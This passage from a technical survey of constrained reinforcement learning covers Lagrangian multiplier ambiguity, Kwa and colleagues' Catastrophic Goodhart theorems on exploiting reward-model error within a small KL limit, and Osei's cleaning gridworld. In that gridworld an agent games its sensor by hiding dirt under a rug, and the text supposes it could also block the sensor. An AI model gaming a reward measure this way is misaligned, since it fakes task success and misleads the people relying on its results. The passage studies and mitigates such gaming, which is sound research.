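In Section 1's example, the optimal multiplier did not identify the best mixture of two policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, shows that the same thing happens in a simple monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

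The Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. No pair of weights singles out the solution:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as soon as it can. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two sites.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that site and stays there.
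- If both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, including one that never leaves the first site.

The zero duality gap from Section 1 still holds. With both weights at 1, the maximum of the Lagrangian is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the largest possible share of time at the base. But the theorem only guarantees that these two values are equal. The solution is one of several policies that maximise the Lagrangian, and since they all give it the same value, maximising it doesn't identify which one is the solution. This ambiguity is probably common, because constrained problems often require a random policy, while a problem with fixed weights always has an optimal policy without randomness.

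Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers an input to the policy. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ₁ and λ₂, and the policy learns the best behaviour for each pair. The dual updates begin only when the agent is in use. The agent starts with both multipliers at zero, acts for a fixed number of steps, then raises the multiplier for any site where it has spent too little time and lowers the multiplier for any site where it has spent more than required.

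Each multiplier then tracks the agent's accumulated shortfall in time at one site. With a step size of 0.5, each period without a visit to a site adds 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, to its multiplier. After seven such periods the multiplier is above 1, and the agent goes to the site and stays there unless the other site's multiplier is higher. Each full period there subtracts about 0.33. In the experiment, the division of time was right on average over all periods but not in any single period.

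If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the measured averages are unbiased, then the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to the multipliers' step size. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

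An ordinary Lagrangian loop can also satisfy the requirements on average if it keeps training while in use, but it reacts more slowly because the policy has to relearn its behaviour whenever the multipliers change. In the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about update 390,000. The methods used different step sizes, so the comparison does not measure the advantage precisely. Methods with last-iterate convergence, such as ReLOAD in Section 3, are instead designed to produce a single final policy that meets the limit without further updates.

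The remedy suits requirements on a long-run average, such as patrol times. It is less suitable for preventing harm, because the agent can exceed a limit for a long time and make up for it later. It also requires someone to keep measuring the cost after deployment.

Language models usually avoid this problem because the KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each λ (Section 5). Chittepu and colleagues show in the LARA paper that this policy's average cost falls as λ rises. The rate of decrease equals the variance of the cost for a given prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. As long as costs vary, each binding limit therefore has exactly one multiplier and one policy.

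A KL penalty would fix the monitoring example if the reference policy chose between the two available actions at random. With both weights at 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the best policy is the one with the lowest KL penalty. This is the reference policy, which happens to be the solution. With other requirements, the penalty would shift the result slightly away from the original optimum.

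### High reward close to the reference model

Even if a policy solves the constrained problem exactly, the reward is only a stand-in for quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask whether a small KL divergence limits the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

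What a satisfied KL constraint guarantees depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches that reward while staying within the limit. Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time but gives responses with extremely high rewards slightly more often.

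For example, suppose the reference gives a reward above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy raises this probability to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 20 | 0.08 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | About 20 | 0.001 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 20 | 0.00002 nats |

The gain stays the same because the rewards grow as fast as their probability shrinks. If the probability were light-tailed, such as e^(−t), the same gain of 20 would require at least 17 nats.

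A second theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference's level as the divergence approaches zero. The entire gain in reward then comes from errors. Neither theorem assumes that quality and error are independent. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and the model fully determines that text.

The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the first row of the table, the reference produces a response with a reward above 1,000 once in a million responses, so a run with 2 million responses would include about two. In the last row, such a response would almost certainly never appear. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless suspect that if the errors were heavy-tailed, a controller that holds the divergence at a fixed target, like the one from Ziegler and colleagues in Section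 4, would leave true quality close to the reference's level. They give an informal argument for this, not a proof.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random text looked roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing useful for exploiting the theorem. A policy that produced the best text it found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

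This is good evidence that these two models do not have the extreme form of the problem, but sampling reveals little about the rarest responses, and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Other kinds of reward may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would rule out the extreme form, but a trading system trained that way would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

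Light tails alone do not guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are also independent and quality has no upper bound. In Gao and colleagues' experiments in Section 6, quality eventually fell instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the size of the error depends on quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and outside that range there is no error. Very high rewards therefore come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, because responses good enough to earn such rewards without error are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues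 give the average quality of these high-reward responses as zero in the limit. It is actually 1, since better responses need less error to reach the same reward. With either value, average quality stops improving however high the reward goes.

A very small KL limit guarantees that the policy's behavior stays close to the reference's. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the two by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the share of harmful responses can therefore rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the policy, and many of the targets in Section 4 were above 2 nats.

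### A cost that measures the gap

In some environments, a limit on cost does guarantee true performance. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent is supposed to carry the dirt to the bin, one patch at a time. A sensor rewards it for every patch that is no longer visible, so hiding dirt under a rug earns as much as removing it. An agent trained only on the sensor's reward covered two patches and delivered none.

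Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each patch the agent covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. Each outcome adds 1 to the sensor's total, and it also adds 1 to either the true total or the cost. In every episode, therefore,

sensor total = true total + cost

If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below K, the true total is at least the sensor total minus K. For example, if three patches have disappeared and the cap is 1, the agent must have delivered at least two. This bound holds in every episode, not only on average.

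Osei tested a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, not the hard cap. The trained agent delivered two of the four patches and covered none, but its final episode still had a cost of 1 because it picked up a third patch without delivering it. The agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from examples of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. Osei tested only one layout, and the paper's figures for the first agent are inconsistent about whether two or three patches disappeared from view. The guarantee follows from the rules of the environment, so it does not depend on these results.

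The bound holds because the cost counts the full amount of any sensor reward gained without doing the work. The same bound holds whenever the measured reward exceeds the true reward by no more than the cost, so the cost does not need to match the excess exactly. A KL penalty lacks this property, since under the heavy-tail theorem the error can be enormous even when the divergence is almost zero. Safe RLHF's cost model also lacks it, because it scores harmfulness and not the reward model's mistakes about helpfulness.

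Outside a small grid, designers rarely know all the ways to exploit a measure. If the cleaning agent could also block the sensor, the sensor total would rise with no delivery and no cost, and the bound would fail until someone added blocking to the list. Osei identifies the same kind of gap in AI tools that design biological sequences and check them with an automated toxicity classifier. For the bound to hold there, the cost would have to count every toxic sequence that the classifier passes, which requires a better toxicity test than the classifier.
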